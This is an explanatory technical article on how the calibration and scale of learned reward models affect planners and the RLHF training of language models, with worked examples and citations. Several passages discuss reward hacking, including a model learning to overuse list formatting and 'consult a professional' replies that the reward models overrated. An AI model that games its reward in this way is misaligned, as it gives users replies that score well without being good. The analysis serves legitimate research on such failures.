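Active learning uses this uncertainty to choose which comparison to ask about next. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested this approach on simulated robots and mazes, with a limit of 60 questions per task. Its method keeps a probability distribution over 200 numbers that control the reward network, and updates the distribution after each answer. On a simulated walking robot, the method had the lowest calibration error of the five compared, and the second-lowest Brier score.

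That comparison covered one task and three training runs. A program generated the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, so the model's main assumption was guaranteed to hold. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from many different people, none of the methods predicted them well. Across all 12 tasks, policies trained on the different actively learned rewards performed about equally well, so better calibration did not visibly produce better behaviour. Calibration may still matter, because Zhou and Biyik measured it on only one of those tasks.

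### Which errors matter to a planner?

A reward model's calibration error can be large even when a planner using it chooses correctly, and tiny when the planner chooses wrongly. Suppose the true reward gaps are 2 between the worst and middle outcomes and 1 between the middle and best, and that these gaps also reflect which gambles people would accept. One reward model triples both gaps, and another makes each gap 1.5. We test both models on equal numbers of comparisons between neighbouring outcomes.

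| Rewards | Gaps | Predicted win rates | Calibration error | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 and 1 | 88% and 73% | 0 | 67% |
| Tripled | 6 and 3 | 99.8% and 95% | 17 points | 67% |
| Evened out | 1.5 and 1.5 | 82% and 82% | 1 point | 50% |

The tripled rewards are badly overconfident, but a planner that only maximises expected reward still makes the right choice every time, because tripling is a positive affine transformation. The evened-out rewards look almost perfectly calibrated, yet a planner that uses them will accept a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome when it should take the middle outcome.

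The reliability diagram doesn't show the second problem because it groups pairs by the gap between their scores, regardless of where those scores lie on the scale. The model is underconfident near the bottom of the scale and overconfident near the top, and the two errors nearly cancel within a bin. Separate diagrams for low-scoring and high-scoring pairs would show both errors.

Overconfidence that varies by topic distorts trade-offs between prompts. Suppose an update to a language model improves its medical replies by 1 and worsens its coding replies by 1.5, and both kinds of prompt are equally common, so the update does more harm than good. If the reward model is twice as confident as it should be about medical replies, it scores this as a gain of 2 and a loss of 1.5, and training favours the update.

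*InfAlign* (2024) provides some evidence that the shape of the scale varies between prompts. It used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 replies to each of ten prompts, then plotted the scores against the replies' ranks. The curves departed from a straight line on most prompts, by different amounts. The paper uses "calibrated" in a different sense, to mean that a reply's score equals its rank among the reference model's replies. A reward model could fail that test and still predict preference rates perfectly, so the experiment doesn't show which shape is right.

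### Stretching the scale or reshaping it

In temperature scaling, the developer chooses the temperature T that makes the predictions fit comparisons held back from training. Setting T = 3 exactly corrects the tripled rewards in the table.

Temperature scaling only rescales rewards, so it can't change a break-even probability. For the evened-out rewards, the best T is about 1.05, which removes the remaining calibration error and leaves the break-even probability at 50%. The method therefore fixes only errors that don't affect a pure expected-value planner's choices. Li and colleagues' results on Gemma are consistent with this. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error by about a third, while agreement with the majority stayed at 80.7%. Fitting a different temperature for each topic, however, does change the balance between topics.

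*Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of reward models that score each step of a solution, describes how isotonic regression can stretch some ranges of scores and compress others without assuming a formula for the curve. The method sorts cases by score, then merges neighbours wherever the higher score goes with a worse average result, and gives the merged cases their joint average.

For example, suppose equal numbers of replies score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and users find 20%, 50%, 40% and 90% of them helpful, respectively. Replies that score 3 are helpful less often than replies that score 2, so the correction gives both groups their average, 45%. The other two groups stay at 20% and 90%. The correction never reverses the order of two replies, but it can give them the same score when their original scores differed.

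If the developer fits the curve to predicted win rates, it can correct the rates without producing a usable reward. Suppose the correction lowers every 80% prediction to 70% and every 94% prediction to 75%. If the middle outcome beats the worst 70% of the time and the best beats the middle 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula requires the best to beat the worst 84% of the time. The corrected figure is 75%, so no three scores fit all three rates, and a planner needs one score per outcome. This kind of correction also can't help the evened-out model, because it adjusts both pairs with a gap of 1.5 by the same amount.

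A developer can instead fit the curve to individual scores, using some trusted measure of each reply's quality. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) did this for a jury of three language models that graded diagnoses, fitting a separate curve for each juror and each type of score. It used 300 expert-panel scores of diagnoses from the models being tested and 30 evaluations of diagnoses made on the ward. The correction reduced the difference between the best and worst diagnostic models from 29% to 13%. A hospital weighing accuracy against price would have less reason to pay for the best model, even if the correction had only shrunk every gap by the same proportion.

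The distances between corrected scores are only as accurate as the measure used to correct them. If experts' grades aren't evenly spaced in value, scores corrected to match them won't be either.

A single curve also can't correct errors that depend on something other than the score. Language-model judges often score longer replies higher regardless of quality. A long reply and a short one might both score 8 when they deserve 6 and 7, and any curve that uses only the score must give them the same new value. To correct for length, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) combines the judge's score and the reply's length into an index, then applies isotonic regression to the index. This can reorder replies, and it made the rankings more accurate in the paper's experiments.

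### Why a correction can expire

A developer fits a correction to a particular set of replies, but training a language model against the reward changes its replies. Roitman warns that this change can invalidate the correction. LeVine and colleagues found that reward models are more sensitive to new replies than to new prompts, which makes the warning more serious.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) concludes that the whole training process may miss the best policy even with unlimited data on the kind of replies the reward model was trained on. If a reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, it learns the best approximation for those replies, and the best approximation for other replies can be different. Suppose quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, but the reward model can only learn a straight line.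 From replies of 100 to 200 words, it correctly learns that longer is better. Training then pushes the language model towards 500 words, where the line is wrong. A temperature or curve fitted to the short replies can't reveal the turning point, however many replies there are.

Reward models don't always lose their calibration when a policy is trained against them. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps against a calibrated judge that estimated whether each answer was correct. The study also recorded whether each of the 25,600 answers in each run was actually correct. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout training. The judge also kept scoring a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 96% of the time.

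An almost constant shortfall has little effect on which answer is chosen. But these answers could be checked against a key, and 100 training steps may not change a small model much. For replies that only people can judge, a developer would have to collect new comparisons during training to find out whether the old correction still holds.

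## How does reward scale affect the training of language models?

Tripling every reward makes no difference to a planner that only maximises expected reward, but it can greatly change the outcome of training a language model. Developers usually combine the reward with a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output distribution away from that of a reference model (typically the same model before this stage of training). The penalty helps keep the model's replies fluent and varied, and limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward. Scaling up the rewards does not scale up the penalty, so the penalty has less influence on training.

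### The best policy under a KL penalty

For each prompt, training tries to maximise the average, over the model's replies y, of

r(y) − β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Here r(y) is the reward, π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities of the reply under the trained model and the reference model, and β is the weight of the penalty. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, state the known solution:

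π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the average. The average becomes

β × log Z − β × KL(π, π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π = π\* and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π\*.

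The reward enters this formula only as r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give replies A and B, A's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The best policy then gives reply A exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as often as B. Doubling the rewards raises this ratio to exp(4) ≈ 54.6. Adding a constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt does not change the best policy, because Z cancels the constant.

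Repeated training also effectively multiplies the reward. Matrenok and colleagues show that N rounds of training with weight β, each using the previous round's model as its reference, have the same best policy as one round with weight β/N.

A developer can correct the unit of the reward by adjusting β, but not the shape of the scale. Suppose three replies are equally likely under the reference model and score 0, 0.4 and 1. With β at 0.5, the best policy gives them 9%, 21% and 70% of the time. If we replace the scores with their square roots, the figures become 8%, 30% and 62%. The distances between scores matter even though the reward for each reply is certain, because the model samples its reply from a probability distribution.

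With a Bradley-Terry reward model, the reward gap between responses A and B is log 3 if labellers pick A 75% of the time. Training with a KL penalty of weight β then multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by 3^(1/β), which is 3 when β is 1, 9 when β is 0.5 and 59,049 when β is 0.1. If labellers reject a trivial spelling mistake 99% of the time, but a dangerous error only 75% of the time because fewer of them notice it, training suppresses the spelling mistake far more strongly. Dividing every reward by T is the same as multiplying β by T, so temperature scaling changes the trained model even though it has no effect on a pure expected-value planner.

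Small differences in reward add up when an agent acts over many steps. Suppose two courses of action are equally likely under the reference model, and one earns 0.1 more at every step. With β at 0.5, the better course becomes 1.2 times as likely as the other in a one-step task and 54.6 times as likely in a 20-step task. A slight error in the reward for each step can therefore largely determine which course the agent takes in a long task, even if β was a sensible choice for single replies. When an action's result depends on chance, the formula uses the action's expected value, since training can change which actions the agent takes but not the odds of each result. An even chance of a reward of 2 or 0 then gets the same weight as a certain reward of 1, so the relative distances between outcomes' rewards also matter, as they do in ordinary expected-value planning.

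### Best-of-n uses only the order

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n replies. Let F(y) be the share of the model's replies that score no higher than y. If no single reply is common, the chance of ending up with y is

n × π(y) × F(y)^(n − 1).

Choosing the highest-reward reply out of n = 4 makes a reply at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as likely and a median one half as likely. A monotone transformation of the reward doesn't change a reply's percentile, so it doesn't change the result, even if the developer uses a different transformation for every prompt. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model that ranks replies perfectly is always optimal for this method.

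The formula also shows that best-of-n has a built-in scale that fixes the distances between rewards, so the developer doesn't have to choose them. Best-of-n gives the same policy as KL-penalised training with log F(y) as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). For example, keeping the best of 11 replies corresponds to a β of 0.1.

### Normalising rewards within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples a group of replies to each prompt and replaces each reward with

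(r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Normalisation applies a positive affine transformation to the scores within each group, so it preserves the relative distances between replies but removes differences in scale between prompts. Suppose half the replies to a medical question score 0 and half score 10, while half the replies to a formatting question score 0 and half score 0.1. After normalisation, the scores in both groups are −1 and 1, so training gives the two questions equal weight.

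Whether normalisation helps depends on where the difference in scale came from. If the differences in value between the medical replies really were 100 times as large, normalisation discards the most important information in the reward. But comparisons of replies to the same prompt don't determine the relative scale between prompts, so the factor of 100 may be an accident of how the reward model generalised. Normalisation replaces an unreliable scale with the assumption that a typical difference between replies matters equally on every prompt. It also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. If β stays the same, dividing a prompt's rewards by 5 has roughly the same effect as multiplying β by 5 for that prompt.

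When rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one are normalised within a group of eight answers, the results depend on how many are correct. If four are correct, each correct answer gets 1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is correct, it gets 2.65 and the wrong answers get −0.38, so a rare success has more weight. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the rewards don't vary and the group provides no signal. With a learned reward, a group of almost equally good replies can cause problems because normalisation magnifies the noise in their scores.

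Before training, *InfAlign* samples 100 replies to each prompt from the reference model. It then normalises each reward by replacing it with its rank among the rewards for those replies. In its experiments, this gave about the same win rate as GRPO for the same KL divergence, without having to sample extra replies during training.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

The formula for the best policy gives the policy that training should reach, but the spread of the rewards affects how quickly training reaches it. Suppose a model gives two replies equally often, and training adjusts one number per reply to raise or lower that reply's probability. The gradient for a reply is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the gradient for the better reply is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With rewards of 0.49 and 0.51, it is 0.5 ×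 0.01 = 0.005. Both reward models rank the replies perfectly, but the first update is 50 times larger with rewards of 0 and 1.

Razin and colleagues measure this spread with the variance of the rewards over the replies that the current model is likely to give. (Multiplying the rewards by c multiplies the variance by c².) They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

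variance^(−1/3),

so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The small gradient alone would not prove this, because it might grow quickly once training began. Their proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, which keeps the gradient from growing fast.

A language model can learn arbitrarily slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair of replies correctly, and can learn quickly from one that misranks almost every pair but gives one good reply a much higher score than the others. The best reward model also depends on the language model. A weak language model will learn slowly from a reward model that distinguishes clearly between good and excellent replies but gives all poor ones about the same score.

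To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using an existing reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five more reward models on the existing model's preferences and made a sixth by compressing the true reward without changing how it ranked responses. All the rewards were on the same overall scale.

| Reward used for training | Variance | Pairs of the model's own replies ranked correctly |
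|---|---|---|
| Five learned reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.11 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned model worked better than training on the true reward. The advantage didn't last, because the true reward levelled off sooner when training on a learned reward, and could start to fall.

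After one pass of training, a reward model's variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and the average of its variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but to make training slow. Variance determines how fast the language model changes, but those changes improve it only if the reward model is accurate. In a further test with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match.

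The main experiments used an algorithm that subtracts an average from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would cancel any compression that was uniform within a prompt, so a low spread may be less of a disadvantage with GRPO. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant would also speed up training, but it would weaken the KL penalty.

Scale can also affect how the probability of each reply changes during DPO training, which widens the gap between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses each update as an upward push on the preferred reply and a downward push on the rejected one. When the replies are similar, a push on one tends to move the other in the same direction. Suppose the upward push alone would change the log probability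 of the preferred reply by 1 and that of the rejected reply by 1.6, while the downward push alone would change them by −1.6 and −4. DPO weights both pushes equally, so the preferred reply changes by −0.6 and the rejected reply by −2.4. The gap widens as intended, but the preferred reply becomes less likely.

Halving only the downward push solves this problem, because the winner then rises by 0.2 and the loser falls by 0.4. Changing β doesn't solve it, since that strengthens or weakens both pushes together. Chen and colleagues adjust the balance between the two pushes during training and report better performance in several settings. They call the method reward calibration, but it is unrelated to whether scores predict preference rates.

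### Log-sigmoid rewards

Developers can also reshape the reward on purpose. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the idea that a reply is good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference reply. They want the trained model to give each reply with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × P(y is good)^(1/β).

Comparing this with the formula for the best policy shows that the reward should be the logarithm of P(y is good). Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is

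u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r₀),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and r₀ is the reward of the reference reply. Far below r₀, the new reward rises almost one for one with the old. Far above r₀, it is almost flat.

If one reply beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, their raw rewards differ by 2.3. With β at 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the odds of the second reply over the first by 10, while training on the log-sigmoid reward multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. The smaller change is safer because a reward model probably can't reliably tell two such replies apart.

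A concave reward curve makes training more cautious because improving a bad reply raises the reward much more than improving a good one. This suits a customer-service bot whose replies only have to be good enough, but not a search for new proofs, where one outstanding result may be worth many failures.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful or harmless. For helpfulness, they set r₀ at the 85th percentile of the untrained model's rewards for each prompt, and for harmlessness they based it on the rewards for variations of "I can't answer that". At every KL divergence they compared, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw one according to two separate judges. The model also used two tricks less often that the reward models scored too highly, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. The reward models had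 only 220 million parameters, so they were probably easier to exploit than current ones.

Both parts of the formula were necessary. Subtracting r₀ without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because it only shifts the rewards by a constant for each prompt. Using the log-sigmoid without subtracting r₀ made the results worse. The zero of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary for each prompt, so without r₀ the log-sigmoid may flatten out while the replies are still bad, or only once they are far better than they need to be.

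### Adding two rewards

The distances between rewards matter again when a developer adds together rewards for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose reply A scores 5 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, reply B scores 1 for both, and both reference rewards are 0.

| Reply | Scores | Raw sum | Log-sigmoid sum | Chance of being good in both respects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
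| A | 5 and −1 | 4 | −0.01 − 1.31 = −1.32 | 0.99 × 0.27 = 27% |
| B | 1 and 1 | 2 | −0.31 − 0.31 = −0.63 | 0.73 × 0.73 = 53% |

A has the higher raw sum, but B has the higher transformed sum. Adding the logarithms of two probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. The transformed sum is therefore the logarithm of the chance that a reply is good in both respects, provided that people's judgments of the two qualities are independent for any given reply.

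In a raw sum, a point of helpfulness always makes up for a point of harm. With the log-sigmoid sum, no amount of helpfulness could make A win, because its helpfulness term can't rise above zero and its harmlessness term is already lower than B's total. The balance between the two qualities now depends on the reference rewards. If we raise the helpfulness reference from 0 to 4, A has a 20% chance of being good in both respects and B only 3%, so A wins.

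Best-of-n sampling also depends on these choices, because transforming only one part of the total can change which response is selected. If we triple the harmlessness scores, A's raw sum falls to 2 and B's rises to 4.

Wang and colleagues compared the transformed sum with the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both in KL-penalised training and when keeping the best of up to 191 replies. They counted a reply as a success if it was above the untrained model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better with both methods, but this measure favours it because the transformed sum is designed to reward replies that are good in both respects. A developer who would accept a little harm for a lot of help might prefer the weighted sum.

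### Quantile rewards

A quantile reward is F(y) itself, measured among the reference model's replies, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

Matrenok and colleagues use it to solve a practical problem. A developer who knew Z could train a model on single replies with their rewards, by adjusting it until β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) matched r(y) − β × log Z. But with raw rewards, Z depends heavily on rare replies with very high scores. If the rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z has an exact formula:

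Z = β × (exp(1/β) − 1).

In QRPO, the optimal policy makes a reply more likely than the reference model does only if the reply's reward quantile exceeds β × log Z. When β is 0.1, this threshold is 0.77, so only the top 23% of the reference model's replies gain probability. Lowering β to 0.01 reduces that share to 5%.

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs, training 225 models with each method. The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The chat columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on two datasets. The last column gives the share of test cases passed on programming problems.

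| Method | Chat, Magpie-Air data | Chat, UltraFeedback data | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 26.1% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 32.7% |

On a second model, Mistral 7B, QRPO was roughly level with the best alternative. These results support the method as a whole but are weak evidence about the quantile scale, because QRPO also differs from the alternatives in learning from single replies. Training for the Magpie-Air models also used just one reference reply per prompt to estimate each quantile, so a reply's reward was 1 if it did at least as well as the reference reply and 0 otherwise.

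A developer can transform the quantile further, for example to reward the best replies more steeply. Matrenok and colleagues prove that many such transformations lead to nearly the same policy when β is small, provided the developer adjusts β in proportion to the transformation's slope at the top of the range. The transformation must be smooth and strictly increasing, with a finite value and a positive slope at that point. The KL divergence between the resulting best policies then shrinks in proportion to β.

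For example, the square of the quantile is twice as steep at the top as the quantile itself, so it needs twice the β. With β at 0.1 for the quantile and 0.2 for the square, the best policies take 63% and 55% of their replies, respectively, from the reference model's top tenth. With β at 0.01 and 0.02, they take 63.2% and 62.6% from its top hundredth. The difference shrinks because a small β concentrates the policy on the best replies, and any smooth curve is almost straight over such a short range.

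The distances between ordinary replies therefore matter less as β falls, but only because the best policy hardly ever gives those replies. Training in practice may not reach that policy. In preliminary experiments, Matrenok and colleagues found that using the logarithm of the quantile made performance slightly worse. They also found that models trained with a small β improved quickly and then deteriorated sharply.

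### Rewards fitted to how the model will be used

The quantile reward is the right one for a developer who wants the trained model to beat the reference model as often as possible when each gives a single reply. *InfAlign* proves this and then examines cases where users see the best of several replies, or where attackers keep trying until they get a harmful one.

Suppose one model always gives replies at the 50th percentile, and another gives half its replies at the 10th and half at the 90th. Their average quantile rewards are equal. In four replies, the second model has a 94% chance of producing at least one at the 90th percentile and the same chance of producing at least one at the 10th. It is therefore the better choice if we keep the best of four replies, but the first model is safer if an attacker picks the worst of four.

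*InfAlign* shows that for any such procedure, some transformation of the reward makes ordinary KL-penalised training produce the best model. The exact transformation is usually too hard to compute, but exp(10F) comes close when the user will see the best of four replies, and −exp(−10F) comes close when an attacker will pick the worst. The first curve is convex and has most of its range in the top tenth of replies, while the second is concave and has most of its range in the bottom tenth.

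In experiments with a PaLM 2 model, the convex curve raised the best-of-four win rate over the best existing method by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries. The concave curve raised the worst-of-four win rate for harmlessness by up to 5%. A larger language model judged the replies, so these gains depend on how well its judgments match people's.

All these transformations keep the replies in the same order but imply very different attitudes to risk. Suppose the reference model's raw rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a gamble gives either a reply at the 90th percentile or one at the 10th. The table shows the probability of getting the 90th-percentile reply at which the gamble is exactly as good as a guaranteed median reply, ignoring the KL penalty.

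| Reward used in training | Break-even probability | Suits a developer who wants |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward r | 50% | Every point of reward to count equally |
| Quantile F | 50% | To beat the reference model as often as possible |
| log σ(r − r₀), with r₀ at the 85th percentile | 58% | Replies that reach a standard |
| log F | 73% | To imitate best-of-n sampling |
| exp(10F) | 2% | The best of several replies to be excellent |
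| −exp(−10F) | 98% | The worst of several replies to be acceptable |

The raw reward and the quantile agree here only because the normal distribution is symmetrical.

### Do bounded rewards prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking happens when training favors replies that score highly without being good. Raw Bradley-Terry rewards have no upper limit, so a single scoring error can have a large effect. Suppose a reward model mistakenly scores a useless reply 20 points above a good one. With β at 0.5, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the useless reply over the good one by exp(40). A quantile reward limits the gap to 1 and the factor to exp(2), or about 7.4.

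Bounding the reward protects the model only if β is large enough. Matrenok and colleagues used β between 0.0003 and 0.003 for their chat models, and at 0.003 a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by exp(333). Bounding also can't correct a wrong ranking. If the reward model ranks a useless reply first, that reply's quantile is 1, and training still favours it over every other reply.

The log-sigmoid reward has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit, whereas quantile rewards are bounded at both ends. A lower bound can hide how bad the worst replies are, much as clipping hid the size of large losses in games. If a dangerous reply is the worst that the reference model gives, its quantile reward is close to 0, while a clumsy reply at the 5th percentile gets 0.05. That gap is about the same as the one between two ordinary replies at the 50th and 55th percentiles. The log-sigmoid reward keeps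 dangerous replies far below clumsy ones if the original reward model did.

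## How much error in the scale can a planner tolerate?

No learned scale is exactly right, so a developer needs to know how much a planner can lose by relying on one that is slightly wrong. The loss has a simple upper limit if the error is small for every outcome, but the planner can lose almost everything if the error is small only on average.

### A limit on the loss

Let u be the true utility of an outcome and v the learned one. Multiplying u by a positive constant a and adding a constant b never changes a choice, so only departures from a × u + b can do harm. Suppose the departure is at most ε for every outcome:

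|v − (a × u + b)| ≤ ε.

A lottery's expected learned value is then within ε of a times its expected true utility, plus b, because an average of errors can't exceed the largest of them. At worst, the learned scale rates the planner's choice ε too high and the best available lottery ε too low. The planner can make this mistake only if the two are at most 2ε apart on the scale a × u + b. Dividing by a converts this to true utility:

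regret ≤ 2ε/a.

The learned scale v = 10√u, for true utilities u from 0 to 100, is correct at both ends and too high everywhere in between. With a = 1 and b = 12.5, the difference v − (u + 12.5) is −12.5 at both ends and +12.5 at u = 25, where v is 50. Everywhere else it lies between these values, so ε is 12.5 and the planner can lose at most 25.

An error in the learned scale can make a planner lose 25 points of expected value. Suppose a sure outcome worth 25 scores 50 on the learned scale, and an even gamble between outcomes worth 0 and 100 also has an expected score of 50. Because the two options tie, the planner may take the sure outcome, even though the gamble has an expected value of 50.

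The limit holds for any number of lotteries and any probabilities. It also holds with a KL penalty, because each policy's penalty is the same whether we use v or a × u + b. The loss then includes the penalty, divided by a.

For a planner that acts over many steps, suppose each step's learned reward is within ε of a × r + b, where r is the true reward. (If the task can end early, b has to be zero.) The errors add up like rewards, to at most ε × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ), so

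regret ≤ 2ε/(a × (1 − γ)).

Suppose one course of action earns 1 at every step and another earns 0.81, but the learned rewards are 0.90 and 0.91, so each is off by ε = 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the planner takes the second course and loses 1.9 in total discounted reward, just under the limit of 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses 19.

Errors at each step do the most damage when the true reward comes only once. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and is worth 1 when complete, without discounting. If the reward model scores each useful step 0.1 too low and each useless step 0.1 too high, the proof scores 1 − (20 × 0.1) = −1, while 20 useless steps score 20 × 0.1 = 2.

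### Why small errors often cost little

The limit describes the worst case, and the loss from most choices is much smaller. Suppose the middle outcome is worth 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the reward model puts it at 45. The planner wrongly refuses gambles with a winning chance between 40% and 45%. It loses almost 5 if the chance is just under 45%, but only 1 if the chance is 41%. If all winning chances are equally common, the average loss across all gambles is 0.125.

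If the model puts the middle outcome at 50 instead, the worst loss doubles to 10, but the average loss quadruples to 0.5 because twice as many gambles are affected and the typical loss on each is twice as large. Halving a small error therefore removes three quarters of the average loss.

If we plot the planner's average result against the winning chance at which it starts to gamble, the curve is flat at its peak, so a cutoff slightly off the peak gives almost the same result. Decision analysts call this a flat maximum. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, note that people had already rediscovered flat maxima "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

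Some psychologists have paid volunteers for correct answers, hoping that self-interest would make them answer as well as possible. One general claim about such payments is that whenever a response depends on a point on a continuum, moving that point a fair distance changes the expected payoff very little. Paying people for accurate probabilities is one case. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who believes 70% and says 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21. Saying 60% or 80% raises it only to 0.22.

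Von Winterfeldt and Edwards also suggest that it makes little difference whether a payoff's value to a person is proportional to its dollar amount, as long as more dollars are always better. That is too optimistic for a planner choosing between a few gambles. The square-root scale puts the middle outcome at 63 instead of 40, which lowers expected value by 2.7 on average if all winning chances are equally common, but by up to 23 on a single choice. The claim also requires a continuum of options, or at least many closely spaced ones. With only two options, a small error may have no effect or may switch the choice.

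Analysts have a practical reason to care about this, because questioning a client about gambles takes time. Kirkwood (2004), in *Approximating Risk Aversion in Decision Analysis Applications*, used simulated decisions to find out when the exact utility curve matters. He recommends first trying an exponential curve,

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/R),

where R is the person's risk tolerance. The curve is nearly straight when R is large compared with the amounts at stake, and a smaller R makes the person more cautious.

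Suppose a client can have $40,000 for certain or an even chance of $100,000. Under an exponential utility curve, the gamble is better if the client's risk tolerance, R, is above about $122,000, and the sure sum is better if R is below that. An analyst who is confident that R is well above $122,000 doesn't need to know it exactly. Kirkwood found that a check of this kind can often identify the better choice without any information about the client's utility. When it can't, the exponential curve is still accurate enough for many decisions. The exception he gives is decisions whose downside risk is at least as large as their upside potential, which may need more detailed study.

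*Simplifying the Choice between Uncertain Prospects Where Preference is Nonlinear* identifies other cases where an exponential curve, or even plain expected value, can replace the person's own curve. Most of its results require that the two lotteries' cumulative distributions, which give the chance of ending up at or below each level, cross at most once. A sure $40,000 and the gamble meet this condition because the gamble is more likely to leave the client below $40,000, while the sure sum is certain to leave them below any higher amount.

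The stakes matter too. Small and Bickel point out that the choice of utility function might not change a small decision but can lead to vastly different recommendations for a large one.

This is reassuring for developers whose reward model curves the scale only mildly and whose planner chooses among moderate outcomes. It is less reassuring about errors confined to particular replies, because no smooth curve describes them.

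### Rare disasters

Suppose a disaster has a true value of −10,000, but the reward model scores it at −100. A planner can do nothing, which is worth 0, or take an action with a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of the disaster. On the learned scale, the action's expected value is 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, so the planner takes it. Its true expected value is 9.9 − 100 = −90.1.

An error in an outcome's reward changes a lottery's expected value by the size of the error multiplied by the outcome's probability, so an error on a rare outcome does little harm unless it is enormous. Errors on disasters can easily be that large, because random labelling errors shrink the largest reward gaps the most. The 2ε/a limit still holds in the example, but at 9,900 it is too large to be useful.

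The same mistake can occur at the top of the scale. If a reward model assigns a reward of 10,000 to a breakthrough worth 100, the planner will give up a certain reward of 50 for a 1% chance of the breakthrough.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually measure a reward model's error as an average over test data, but the planner's regret depends on a different average. Let e be the departure of the learned value from a × u + b, now with its sign. Because the planner's choice has the highest expected learned value,

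a × regret ≤ (average e for the chosen action) − (average e for the best action).

Both averages are over the outcomes of an action, and the chosen action may be one that hardly ever occurs in the test data.

Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, and a dangerous reply worth 0 makes up 1% of the data. A reward model scores every other reply perfectly but gives the dangerous one 1.01, so its average error is about 1%. A planner that picks the highest score always chooses the dangerous reply and gets a reward of 0, even when better replies are available.

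In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) consider tasks with finitely many states and actions, and measure the average absolute error over the data as a fraction of the true reward's range. Suppose a policy has high regret, and the steps it can take make up less than a share ε of the data. A reward function that gives all these steps the maximum reward and matches the true reward everywhere else has an average error below ε, but makes the bad policy optimal.

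They also prove that a low enough average error does guarantee low regret if every possible step has some chance of appearing in the data. For a single choice, the 2ε/a limit shows how low that error must be. If the rarest action makes up a share d of the data, the error on any one action can't exceed the average error divided by d. With d at 1% and an average error of 0.001, no error exceeds 0.1 and the planner loses at most 0.2. With d at one in a million, the same guarantee requires an average error of 0.0000001.

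Choosing the data more cleverly doesn't always help. If no two of 1,000 bad policies share a step, at least one of them accounts for no more than 0.1% of the steps in any given dataset. A language model has far more than 1,000 ways to give a bad reply.

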